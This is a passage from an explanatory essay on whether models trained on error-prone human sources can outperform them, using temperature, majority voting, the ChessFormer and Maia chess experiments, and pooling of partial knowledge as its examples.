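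A formula fitted to one person's judgements is closer to a language model, and psychologists have tested how accurate such formulas are. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each judged from personality-test scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted the weighted sum of the test scores that best predicted that psychologist's judgements. He didn't use the true diagnoses to fit the formulas, yet they were on average more accurate than the psychologists. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which compares several such studies, gives the average correlation with the diagnosis as 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas.

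The usual explanation is that a psychologist applies roughly the same weights to every patient but departs from them when tired or distracted, and the formula doesn't. Dawes found a reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. When he chose weights at random, fixing only their signs to be sensible, the formulas reached 0.30, and with equal weights they reached 0.34. So a good part of the advantage came from using a weighted sum at all, rather than from the psychologists' particular weights. A language model can represent far more complicated patterns than a weighted sum, so it may not get the same benefit. Cunningham adds that simple formulas beat experts early on only where a judgement used few cues, and that computers took about 70 more years to catch up with people on many other judgements.

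### Tests on models

Zhang and colleagues' main test uses chess, but they also ran two smaller ones. In the first, they gave several pretrained language models, with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages from a dataset called SQuAD 2.0. Lowering the temperature improved the answers, whether scored by exact match with the reference answer, word overlap, or agreement in meaning as judged by another language model. This supports the claim that sampling adds mistakes which a low temperature removes. It doesn't show that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text, because nobody knows how those people would have scored on these questions.

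The second test is a simulation in which the sources' skill is known. Each input is a list of 100 random numbers, and a linear rule assigns it to one of ten classes. Five simulated experts each use a copy of the rule with random noise added to every weight. For each of 10,000 examples, one randomly chosen expert supplies the label, and a linear model learns from the labeled examples. The model outperformed the best expert when the experts differed enough from one another and the temperature was low.

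Unlike the bookkeeper, each of these experts always gives the same label to the same input, so a model trained on just one of them would have no random variation to remove. The improvement comes entirely from differences between the experts. The simulation also makes learning easier, since a linear model has exactly the right form for the task. Abreu and colleagues found the same effect of temperature when they trained GPT-2 on sentences from simulated writers with independent errors.

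In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) show what happens when the vote goes wrong. They fine-tuned Flan-T5, a language model already trained to follow instructions, on multiple-choice questions labeled by three simulated annotators. One annotator gave the true answer 90% of the time and the other two only 10% of the time, choosing among the wrong answers at random. Each question had a label from just one annotator, so about 37% of the labels were correct.

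On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, the largest model (780 million parameters) still answered 61% of test questions correctly, against 72% when trained on true labels. On PIQA, which has two options, it scored 26%, against 78% with true labels and 50% for random guessing. In both cases, about 37% of the training labels were correct. With four options, the errors were spread over three wrong answers, each with about 21% of the labels, so the right answer was still the most common. With two options, every error went to the same wrong answer, which then had 63% of the labels. Some of the 61% surely came from what Flan-T5 already knew, and neither score approaches the best annotator's 90%, but the contrast shows that accuracy depends heavily on whether mistakes are spread over several wrong answers.

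Ghiasvand and colleagues' remedy is to learn how reliable each annotator is. They model the probability that annotator $i$ gives label $y$ to question $Q$ as

$$\beta_i\,P_\theta(y\mid Q)+\frac{1-\beta_i}{K},$$

where $P_\theta$ is the language model's own prediction, $K$ is the number of options and $\beta_i$ is the annotator's estimated expertise. This is the noisy source of Proposition 3 with a separate noise level for each person. Training adjusts the expertise values together with the model and uses no true answers. It raised the PIQA score from 26% to 76%. Labels alone can't reveal that the minority is right, since two annotators who usually pick the same wrong answer look like a reliable majority. Presumably the model's earlier training supplied the missing information.

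Another test used labels from real crowd workers, who had marked Wikipedia comments as toxic, neutral or healthy. It deliberately combined the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. The 250-million-parameter model scored 66.6% when trained on the workers' majority vote. Training on all their labels separately, which preserved the disagreements, raised the score to 70.8%, and adding estimates of each worker's expertise raised it to 73.1%. On a dataset whose raters were all about equally reliable, the estimates made practically no difference. The method requires knowing who gave each label, which a model trained on web pages can at best infer from the text.

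### Why long answers are harder

The propositions treat an answer as a single choice, but a language model writes an answer one token at a time. Choosing the most likely token at each step may not produce the most likely answer. Suppose 60% of writers begin their answer to an arithmetic question with "About" and then split equally among three wrong numbers, while 40% begin with "Exactly" and all give the right number. At a temperature near zero, the model begins with "About" and then gives a wrong number, even though each complete wrong answer has a probability of only 20%, compared with 40% for the right one.

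Searching for the most likely complete text doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can express the same answer in many ways. If the writers who know the right number word it in ten different ways and those who have it wrong all use the same phrase, the wrong phrase may be the most likely text even if most writers are right, so the vote should group together different wordings of the same answer.

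A method called self-consistency does this. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model writes out its reasoning many times at a temperature above zero, and a program extracts the final answer from each attempt and picks the most common one. If attempt $j$ of $m$ ends in answer $a_j$, the chosen answer is

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_j=a].$$

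The temperature has to be above zero, since otherwise all the attempts would be identical. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter base model from Google, scored about 57% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K when it made a single attempt and always took the most likely token. With 40 attempts per problem, the method raised the score to about 74%.

Condorcet's formula applies directly to a majority vote among a model's attempts at a question, because the attempts are independent draws from the same model. But since they all come from one model, the vote settles on that model's most frequent answer, even when that answer is wrong. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, and there is no obvious way to do it with essays.

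Small errors also add up over a long solution. If a solution takes 100 steps and the right token has a probability of 0.99 at each, sampling at temperature 1 completes it without a mistake only 37% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, with one wrong alternative per step, the chance of a mistake at each step falls to about 1 in 10,000, and the success rate rises to 99%. Removing random errors can therefore help far more in a long solution than in a one-word answer. But shared errors also matter more in a long solution. If the right token has a probability of only 0.4 at one of the 100 steps and a wrong one has 0.6, sampling at a temperature near zero fails every time, while sampling at temperature 1 still succeeds about 15% of the time.

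This arithmetic assumes that a mistake doesn't affect later steps, but a model continues from whatever it has already written. Cunningham notes that systems trained purely to imitate behave unreliably in situations that their training data didn't contain, and a text with an odd mistake in the middle may be such a situation. The further the text drifts from anything people wrote, the less the model's training helps it continue.

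*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of random mistakes by adding randomness to 29 open, instruction-tuned models. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, tried to fix 100 software faults. Each attempt involves dozens of commands, and one malformed command can end it. At a temperature of 2, the model fixed none of the faults with plain sampling, because its commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. When a rule discarded all but the leading candidate tokens at each step, usually leaving just one, the same model fixed 51 at the same temperature. The network already had the knowledge to fix those faults, but random choices among unlikely tokens had prevented the model from using it.

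At temperatures up to 1, neither the temperature nor the choice of rule made much difference in their results. Every rule they tried scored between 61% and 64% on a set of programming problems. These models had received later training, which may already have concentrated their probabilities on a few tokens, so the result doesn't show how much a base model would gain from a lower temperature.

Picking likely tokens also doesn't keep a long text good. Language models, especially smaller ones, tend to fall into repeated phrases and loops in long texts. Low temperatures can make this worse, because once a phrase has appeared twice, a third appearance becomes likely, and a program that always takes the most likely token can't escape the loop. When Roush and colleagues forced ten models to write stories of 16,000 tokens at temperature 1, another model graded the openings about 5 out of 10 and the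 endings about 2.5. Scores fell as much under the rule that nearly always kept only the most likely token as under the other rules.

### Learning from long, noisy texts

So far the model has known its sources' frequencies exactly, and the only problem was how to choose from them. With long texts, learning what an error-free source would have written may itself be out of reach. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a source that at each step follows a good policy $\pi^*$ with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise acts at random according to some noise distribution $\nu$:

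$$\pi^*_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*+\eta\,\nu.$$

The learner sees only the noisy source's work, but must do as well as the source would have without the noise. For a single step, this is close to Proposition 3. For a sequence of $H$ steps, Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of example sequences needed grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, even if the learner knows the level and kind of noise. With an error rate of $\eta = 1\%$, this factor is about 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000.

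Only a fraction $(1-\eta)^H$ of the sequences contain no error. After the first error, the source may be in a position it would never have reached otherwise, so the rest of the sequence may contain no information about what to do in the right position. Zhang and colleagues' theory doesn't show the effect of this loss of information because it assumes unlimited data.

The cost largely disappears if the learner can ask questions. Sriraman and colleagues let the learner write its own sequence and then ask the noisy source what it would do at each step. Because the learner no longer has to wait for a sequence that happens to be free of errors, the amount of data needed grows at most polynomially with length. When the error-free source always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner doesn't even need to know the noise level, provided that

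$$\eta(1+\rho)<1,$$

where $\rho$ now stands for the largest probability that the noise gives to any one action. The right action then has a probability of at least $1-\eta$ and each wrong one at most $\eta\rho$, so the condition guarantees that the right action is the most likely. If all the noise falls on one wrong answer, $\rho$ is 1 and the source must be right more than half the time, as in Condorcet's theorem. If the noise is spread thinly over thousands of tokens, the source can be wrong most of the time.

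In one experiment, small networks were trained to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out the intermediate steps. The source they learned from had a 20% chance of making an error at each token, and everything it wrote after its first error was random. At that rate, about one in 800 solutions of just 30 tokens would be free of errors. Networks that imitated finished solutions made no progress, even after more than a million examples. Other networks wrote their own solutions, always choosing their most likely token, and the noisy source responded to each step. These networks reached perfect accuracy.

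Training on existing text resembles the first method. A model can learn from what Tycho Brahe wrote, but Brahe can't continue the model's own half-finished calculation. Getting that kind of help from a source belongs to later training, so the exponential result applies to prediction alone. That result describes a worst case, and the experiment used an unusually destructive kind of noise. Most people who make a slip in a long calculation don't write nonsense from then on. They often notice and correct it, and what they publish has usually been through several such corrections.

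## Do models trained on weak chess players play better than those players?

A chess game is a long text in which one slip can decide the result, and its writers have measured skill. Lichess, a free chess server, rates every player from their results. Researchers can therefore train a model only on players below a chosen rating, let it play, and see whether its own rating ends up higher. If one player is rated $d$ points above another, the usual Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of

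$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points implies a score of about 76%, and a lead of 500 about 95%. Lichess uses a refinement called Glicko-2, which keeps roughly this scale and adds an estimate of how uncertain each rating is. An average player is rated around 1500.

### Maia

Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) describes nine neural networks that imitate people at different levels. The first was trained on games between players rated 1100 to 1199, and the last on games between players rated 1900 to 1999. Each network was trained on 12 million games to predict the move a person made in a given position. Most chess engines search many moves ahead, but Maia Chess tells users to switch this search off, so that the program plays the move the network predicts a person is most likely to make. This amounts to a temperature of zero, so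 a network always plays the same move in the same position.

In June 2024, Lichess rated the bot trained on players rated in the 1100s at 1459 in blitz, where games last a few minutes, and at 1578 in classical, the slowest category. In May, it rated the bot at 1513 in rapid, which falls between the two. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1459 should score about 82% against one rated 1199, the top of the range the bot learned from.

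Maia's developers explained in their announcement on Lichess that playing this bot is more like playing a committee of 1100-rated players than a single one, because the players' individual mistakes tend to average out. They added that Maia still makes plenty of human-like blunders. Their measurements suggest that it would repeat about a quarter of people's terrible blunders, such as leaving the queen to be captured, because it predicted those exact moves about that often and it plays the move it predicts. In the other cases it would have played a different move, though not necessarily a good one.

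The bots' later ratings support the developers' claim that every Maia plays above its training range, but only for the weaker networks. The bot trained on players rated in the 1500s had a Lichess rapid rating of 1662 in June 2024, modestly above its training range. The bot trained on players rated in the 1900s had a Lichess blitz rating of only 1644 that month and 1686 by April 2026, still more than 200 points below the weakest players it learned from. Some of this shortfall may come from opponents reusing winning lines against a bot that repeats its moves, although the developers gave the bots varied openings to prevent this.

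*Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a blog post by the Lichess user jk_182, avoids that problem by testing the networks on 20,552 chess puzzles. Scored on whether they found the first move, the networks trained on players rated in the 1100s, 1500s and 1900s performed like players rated 1411, 1434 and 1435. In most positions that jk_182 looked at, the networks chose the same move. Puzzle ratings are on a different scale from game ratings, so the absolute numbers mean little, but the networks trained on the lowest-rated and highest-rated players differed by only 24 points, even though those players were 800 points apart.

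### ChessFormer

The first Maia's rating of about 1500 was the main inspiration for Zhang and colleagues' chess experiments. Maia takes the board position as input, but they wanted to test a language model. Their ChessFormer is a 50-million-parameter network that reads a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. They did not give it the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. They took the training games from the roughly one billion that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second on games by players up to 1300 and a third on games by players up to 1500.

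Zhang and colleagues tested the models at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three reduced strength levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere puts the 1000 model at about 1450. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as Proposition 1 predicts for a temperature of 1. The model capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap at any temperature.

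The vote in this experiment differs slightly from the one in the theory. ChessFormer writes each move one character at a time, so even at a temperature near zero it may not play the most popular move. This probably makes the vote less effective, so it gives no reason to doubt the gain.

A second, more important difference is that almost every position after about move 15 is new, so a model can't count the moves that earlier players made in it. ChessFormer has to infer what players would do from similar games. To show that it can, Zhang and colleagues plotted the network's internal representations of many games and found that positions with similar winning chances tended to lie close together. The plot makes their account plausible, but we can't use it to determine how much of the improvement comes from cancelling people's errors and how much from the way the network generalizes.

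### Where the improvement comes from

To see what a low temperature does to individual moves, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that the first model played at 0.001 against Stockfish's lowest level. For each of its moves, about 38 per game, they also drew 100 alternative moves from the same model at a temperature of 1. Stockfish at full strength then estimated the chance of winning after each move. The gain in a position $x$ is

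$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \hat f_{0.001}(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \hat f_{1}(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)],$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the estimated chance of winning after move $y$ and the subscripts are temperatures. The last three columns of the table show how often the model's move was among the best according to Stockfish.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Best move | Best three | Best five |
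|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain of 2.15 percentage points can add up to a difference of hundreds of rating points because the model has a chance to gain on every move. In most positions the temperature hardly matters, but in a few it changes the chance of winning by more than five percentage points. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and Black loses heavily unless the rook goes to e4. At a temperature of 1, the model still gives some probability to the losing moves, and lowering the temperature shifts that probability to the correct rook move.

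This fits how weak players lose. Someone rated 1000 may play reasonable moves for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If other players would blunder in different positions, choosing the most likely move avoids nearly all of these blunders. The model still isn't a strong player. Even at the lowest temperature, it missed Stockfish's first choice about 70% of the time, and on average it was more likely to lose than to win.

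### How reliable are the ratings?

ChessFormer never played the people it learned from. Its rating comes from games against Stockfish, so any error in Stockfish's ratings carries over to ChessFormer's. Zhang and colleagues estimated the ratings of three Stockfish levels by having Stockfish play several hundred games on Lichess against three Maia bots. They obtained 1552, 1842 and 2142, with a margin of about 45 points for the first two and 59 for the third. A model that does well against a weakened engine might also do worse against people, who make different mistakes.

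Most of the information about the models' ratings comes from the 100 games against Stockfish's lowest level, which is rated 1552. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 would score about 43% against that level, but only 12% and 2% against the other two. A player rated 1000 would score about 4% against the lowest level. Over 100 games, the difference between 4 and 43 points is far too large to be luck. If Stockfish's rating were 100 points too high, the first model would still be well above its cap, but the second model's lead of about 200 points would be halved.

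ChessFormer forfeited a game only if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, an allowance that a person at a board doesn't get for misremembering the position. This rule mainly helps the model at high temperatures, because at a temperature of 0.001 the five attempts are almost always identical. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) found the same pattern in another chess model trained on text. When that model had up to 100 attempts per move, raising the temperature as high as 3.5 produced more legal moves. Retries therefore can't explain why ChessFormer played best at the lowest temperature.

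Time pressure is a more serious complication. Lichess's archive includes bullet games, in which each player has only a minute or two for all their moves. Maia's developers excluded these games, and also dropped every move by a player with less than 30 seconds left, because players who are short of time may move almost at random. Zhang and colleagues mention no filter except the rating cap. Part of ChessFormer's advantage may therefore come from facing no time pressure, since the players it learned from might have avoided some of the same mistakes if they had had more time. The model still outperforms them under the formal definition, which compares it with people as they actually played.

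The rating also describes play in fairly normal games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested other text-trained chess models with opponents that tried to provoke an illegal move. Models trained on a large set of Lichess games seemed surprisingly robust after ordinary openings, but they failed much more often after 10 to 30 random legal moves by each side. The paper suggests that these models looked reliable because predicting sensible moves kept them in familiar positions. ChessFormer could have the same weakness, so an opponent who deliberately played strange moves might beat it more often than its rating implies.

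### Why did the third model fail?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. If so, players rated 1500 are weaker because most of them lack knowledge that players rated 2000 have, and taking a majority vote among them wouldn't make up for it.

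As a check, they measured how much players disagree in the same position. If $f(y|x)$ is the share of players who chose move $y$ in position $x$, and there are $|\mathcal{Y}|$ legal moves, the measure is

$$\frac{-\sum_y f(y|x)\log_2 f(y|x)}{\log_2|\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

The measure of disagreement is 0 when everyone plays the same move and 1 when all legal moves are equally popular. On average, disagreement was greatest in the data capped at a rating of 1000 and smallest in the data capped at 1500, as the researchers expected. These averages cover only positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, about 3,000 positions per dataset. They come from openings, the beginning of the middlegame and endgames. Stronger players may agree more in openings because they have memorized them, and the measure misses most of the middlegame, where many games are decided. It also counts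 all disagreement, although a vote helps only if players make different mistakes but agree on good moves.

Another explanation is that all three models reached the limit of the network. Their ratings were about the same, although their sources differed by as much as 500 points. A network of 50 million parameters that reconstructs the board from text and never looks ahead might play at about 1500 however strong the players in its training data are. The diversity explanation also predicts similar ratings, since it treats the weaker players as noisy versions of the stronger ones, so these results don't distinguish between the two. Training the same network on players rated 2000 could distinguish them, because a network at its limit would stay near 1500. Training a much larger network on the data capped at 1500 could too.

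Other evidence is mixed. According to *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), ChessLLM, a language model that learned from positions paired with Stockfish's preferred moves, reached a rating of only about 1530, even with ten attempts per move. Its teacher was far above human level, so noisy or uniform human data can't explain the low rating. By contrast, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' model despite the name, reports ratings of roughly 2000 to 2500 for networks that learned from strong engines and play without search. Those networks see the board directly, and their ratings come from a different pool of opponents, but the results show that lack of search alone can't explain ChessLLM's low rating.

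The strongest Maia, which learned from players rated 1900 but plays at about 1650, supports the idea of a limit more directly. A lack of diversity can explain why a model plays no better than its sources, but a perfect copy of those players, sampling at a temperature of 1, should still play at about 1900. Maia has either failed to learn something those players can do or lost it by always choosing the most popular move. The first seems more likely, because players at that level work out sequences of moves during the game, while the network has only one forward pass per move.

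### Is it more than a crowd effect?

Some sceptics consider "transcendence" a grand name for an ordinary ensemble effect, the same one that made the crowd's guess about the ox so accurate. They also point out that the benefit fades as the players improve, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a model might outperform the best human experts. Zhang and colleagues would accept much of this. They connect their result with a long line of work on combining many weak predictors, describe the effect as "just denoising of errors", and state that it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

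Programmable Mutter's newsletter article *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* praises the experiment for this reason. It describes language models as a way to pool what many people know, and presents ChessFormer as an example of how the pooling works. But it also cites the paper as evidence that such models are not becoming general intelligences. That goes further than the paper does, and an experiment designed to isolate the removal of mistakes provides little evidence about what else a network might learn.

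*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) exaggerates in the opposite direction. It says that transcendence includes combining different experts' strengths into "novel, superior strategies", and cites Abreu and colleagues. The ChessFormer results show no such strategies. Abreu and colleagues study how a model can combine knowledge from different sources, but they say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

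The sceptics are right about the mechanism, but "ordinary" understates the effect. A model trained on games by players rated at most 1000, with no information about which moves were good, reached a rating of 1450 or 1500. The experiment gives no reason to expect a similar gain over grandmasters. Their mistakes are presumably harder to avoid, and more of them may be mistakes that most grandmasters would make.

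### Newer models of human play

Work on human chess since 2024 has mostly aimed at predicting people's moves more accurately, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with capped ratings. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3, introduced by Monroe and colleagues, the most accurate human move predictor. Maia-3 has 79 million parameters and takes the players' ratings as an input, so one network covers all levels. On 884,049 positions from blitz games, it predicted the person's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia networks. Monroe and colleagues left out moves made with little time on the clock.

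Better prediction of this kind doesn't necessarily make a model play more like an individual. The score counts only whether the model's first choice matches the move played, so a model scores best by always choosing the most common move. A bot that always plays its first choice therefore still plays like a majority vote of many players, even if it predicts well. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes the measure because it misses the natural variability of human decisions.

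A model trained on many people's games keeps some of the habits those players share. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared Maia's moves with those of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, and found that Maia was more inclined to capture pieces and give check, as people are. Maia was also less inclined to move on the sides of the board, but it did not show another human bias, a reluctance to move pieces backwards.

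In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined what Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3, represents internally when it predicts a weak player's blunder. They selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to the lowest rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal states. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating setting. So when Maia-2 predicts that a weak player will overlook a threat, the network usually still represents that threat.

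To test whether this information was usable, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move and contains 8.2% of the parameters. With Maia-2 set to ratings below 1200, the retrained model chose the best move in 82.8% of new positions of the same kind, up from 14.4%. This is evidence against one version of Kulveit's suggestion that a network predicts systematic errors by following the same faulty procedure. At least in these positions, Maia-2 is closer to the teacher in Yudkowsky's example, who can predict a pupil's wrong answer while knowing the right one.

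The result doesn't show that a model trained only on weak players would have the same knowledge. Maia-2 also trained on games by players rated 2000 and above, and may have learned to detect those threats from them. Jiao and colleagues also helped the retrained layer by training it on the best moves and choosing positions that Maia-2 could already solve at its highest setting. Repeating the experiment on ChessFormer 1000 would show how much of this knowledge a network can get from weak players alone.

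## What can a model gain when each writer knows only part of the relevant information?

Unlike chess players, who see the whole board, most people who write about the world see only part of what matters, and this can lead to mistakes. A doctor may blame a patient's cough on a cold because she doesn't know that his blood-pressure tablets can cause coughing. Or she may know this but miss the mention of the tablets when she skims his referral letter. She might make the same wrong diagnosis every time if she saw him on ten different days, so her mistake isn't a random slip like the bookkeeper's.

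A language model has an advantage in both situations. Its training text includes work by people who know about the tablets, and each forward pass processes the whole letter if it fits in the context (the text that the model can process at once). The model can still get the answer wrong, because it can fail to learn a fact that few people mention or fail to use a line that it has processed.

Learning from many partly informed writers can help a model in three ways. If different writers lack different facts, choosing the most likely answer works like a vote in which the mistakes caused by those gaps cancel out. If people write mostly about what they know, the model learns each subject mainly from those who know it well. And a model may combine facts that no single writer had.

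### People who write about what they know

The hydrologist and the entomologist from the first section each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's, or 70% overall. Suppose that each also supplies 80% of the text on their own subject and 20% of the text on the other's. On a question about water, a model that copies these frequencies exactly and samples at a temperature of 1 is right with probability

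$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.5=0.82.$$

The same holds for insects, so the model scores 82% overall. It beats each of its sources by 12 points, even though the temperature has not been lowered.

This seems to contradict the proof that a perfect copy sampled at a temperature of 1 can't outperform its best source. But that proof assumes that every source is equally likely to answer every question, and Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption. They write $g(i|x)$ for the probability that input $x$ comes from expert $i$, so the distribution that the model learns becomes

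$$\bar f(y|x)=\sum_i g(i|x)\,f_i(y|x).$$

The weights can now favour the better source on each question. If the two scientists wrote equally often about both subjects, the model would score 70%, the same as each scientist. If each wrote 80% of the text on the other's subject, the model would score only 58%.

For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a perfect copy can outperform both only if

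$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big]>0,$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is the expected reward of expert $a$ on question $x$. In words, each expert must tend to write more about the questions on which they are better. For the two scientists, the product is $0.4\times 0.6=0.24$ on both subjects. The proof concerns sampling at a temperature of 1.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the hydrologist were right 90% of the time about water and 70% about insects, while the entomologist were right 50% of the time about both. If the hydrologist wrote 80% of the text on water and half of the text on insects, the expression would be 0.12, which is above zero, but the model would score 71%, below the hydrologist's overall 80%. When one source is better than the others at everything, any mixing at this temperature makes the model score below that source.

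Lowering the temperature improves the model trained on the original pair further, but how much depends on why the scientists make mistakes. If each scientist has fixed beliefs, the most likely answer about water is always the hydrologist's, and the model reaches 90%. If they instead make mistakes at random each time they answer, and each question has two possible answers, the right answer has a probability of 82% on every question, so the model always chooses it and reaches 100%. With fixed beliefs, choosing the most likely answer can make a model as good as the best-informed person on each subject, but no better. Cunningham therefore thinks that meeting his super-strong standard would take something more, such as combining what different people know.

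How much a model gains from combining what different people know depends on who does the writing. Cunningham points out that the most talkative people may be the least accurate on some subjects, such as conspiracy theories and partisan politics, and that a model should then do worse than the average person. The quality of the answer also depends on how the question is worded. He quotes a blogger who observed that ChatGPT gives more intelligent answers to more intelligent questions, just as it answers Spanish questions in Spanish.

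A model may learn to discount a prolific but unreliable source if its training text contains enough evidence against that source. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarizes two earlier studies in which researchers trained models on claims from reliable and unreliable sources, along with other text that agreed with the reliable sources and contradicted the unreliable ones. The models absorbed more from the reliable sources.

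### When most people lack the same fact

Gaps in knowledge cancel out in a vote only if they differ from person to person. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives the example of asking a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people know only that Philadelphia is a large and famous city there. If 60% of writers say yes, a model that always outputs the most likely answer will output "yes" every time, even though the informed 40% said no.

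Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a remedy in *Nature* in 2017. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The "surprisingly popular" method then chooses the answer that receives more votes than people predicted on average.

To see why this can work, suppose that 40% of people would say no if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 10% if it were. Suppose also that everyone knows these rates and considers both possibilities equally likely before consulting their own memory. By Bayes' rule, someone whose memory suggests yes sees a 40% chance that Philadelphia isn't the capital, and so expects 22% of people to say no. Someone whose memory suggests no sees an 80% chance, and expects 34%. The average prediction is about 27%, but 40% actually say no, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the method chooses it.

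The exact figures don't matter. Anyone who isn't certain must predict something between 10% and 40%, so the actual share of "no" is above the average prediction when "no" is right (40%) and below it when "no" is wrong (10%). *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes the method for this case of two possible worlds. The right answer must be more common in the world where it is true than in the other, but it doesn't need a majority. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024), the method provably finds the truth as the crowd grows, even when experts are a minority. People may reason less consistently than the proof requires.

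A language model learns how often people give each answer, but its training text rarely includes their predictions of how others will answer. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) cites results showing that the truth is generally hard to recover without these predictions. Some sentences do include one. Someone who writes that Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg, and not Philadelphia as many people think, both answers the question and predicts what others will say. People who believe it is Philadelphia seldom mention Harrisburg. A network could in principle learn to give sentences like the first more weight, but lowering the temperature doesn't do this.

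### Averaging is not pooling

Even when nobody is mistaken about anything, an average of opinions can waste information. Suppose two doctors have each seen a different test result for the same patient, who was as likely as not to have a disease before the tests. Each result alone justifies 80% confidence that he has it. If the two tests are independent apart from both depending on the disease, each multiplies the odds by four, and someone who saw both results should have a confidence of

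$$\frac{0.8\times 0.8}{0.8\times 0.8+0.2\times 0.2}=\frac{16}{17}\approx 94\%.$$

The average of the doctors' opinions stays at 80%, and so does a model that copies that average.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would also turn 80% into 94%, but only by coincidence, because the temperature rule squares both probabilities and so gives the same formula. It would still produce 94% if both doctors had seen the same test result, even though the correct probability would then be 80%.

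A rarer disease shows that lowering the temperature can't replace pooling the evidence. Suppose only 10% of such patients have the disease, and each test result alone raises the probability to 40%. Each doctor sees one result and thinks the patient probably doesn't have it. Averaging their estimates still gives 40%, and lowering the temperature only makes the model more certain that the patient doesn't have the disease. Yet each result multiplies the odds by six, so the two together raise them from 1:9 to 36:9, a probability of 80%.

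To reach the 80%, a model needs the doctors' evidence, not just their conclusions. If both test results are in its context and it has learned from other texts what each result implies, it may give an answer that neither doctor could have given.

Cunningham proves that this can happen in a simple model where every answer is a sum of separate effects. Here is a version of his example with invented figures. A loaf rises to 10 centimetres with the standard recipe. One baker has tried using less yeast and got 8 centimetres, and another has tried a shorter proving time and got 7. Neither has made both changes. A model that learned from both bakers' notes could calculate

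$$8+7-10=5$$

centimetres for a loaf with both changes. The calculation is right only if the effects add up, which in real dough they may not. The gain therefore comes from the learner's assumptions as well as from the bakers' notes.

The bakers also have to write only about recipes they have tried. Cunningham conjectures that if both wrote down guesses about every possible recipe, the model would learn the average of their beliefs. It would then do worse than each baker on the recipes that baker had tried.

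### A test with invented facts

Abreu and colleagues built a small fictional world in which they could list everything the writers know, which nobody can do for the web. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones. The resulting world had about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." Each simulated expert believes some of these facts and has false versions of others, with the right name replaced by a wrong one of the same type. The experts write short paragraphs about what they believe. The researchers trained a different model, GPT-2, on these paragraphs and then tested whether it could complete the true sentences.

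In the voting experiment, each expert knew a random part of the facts. With 100 experts who each knew 20%, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own at a temperature of 1. The gain at a temperature of zero is large because about 20 experts know the right name on a typical question, while the others rarely agree on a wrong one.

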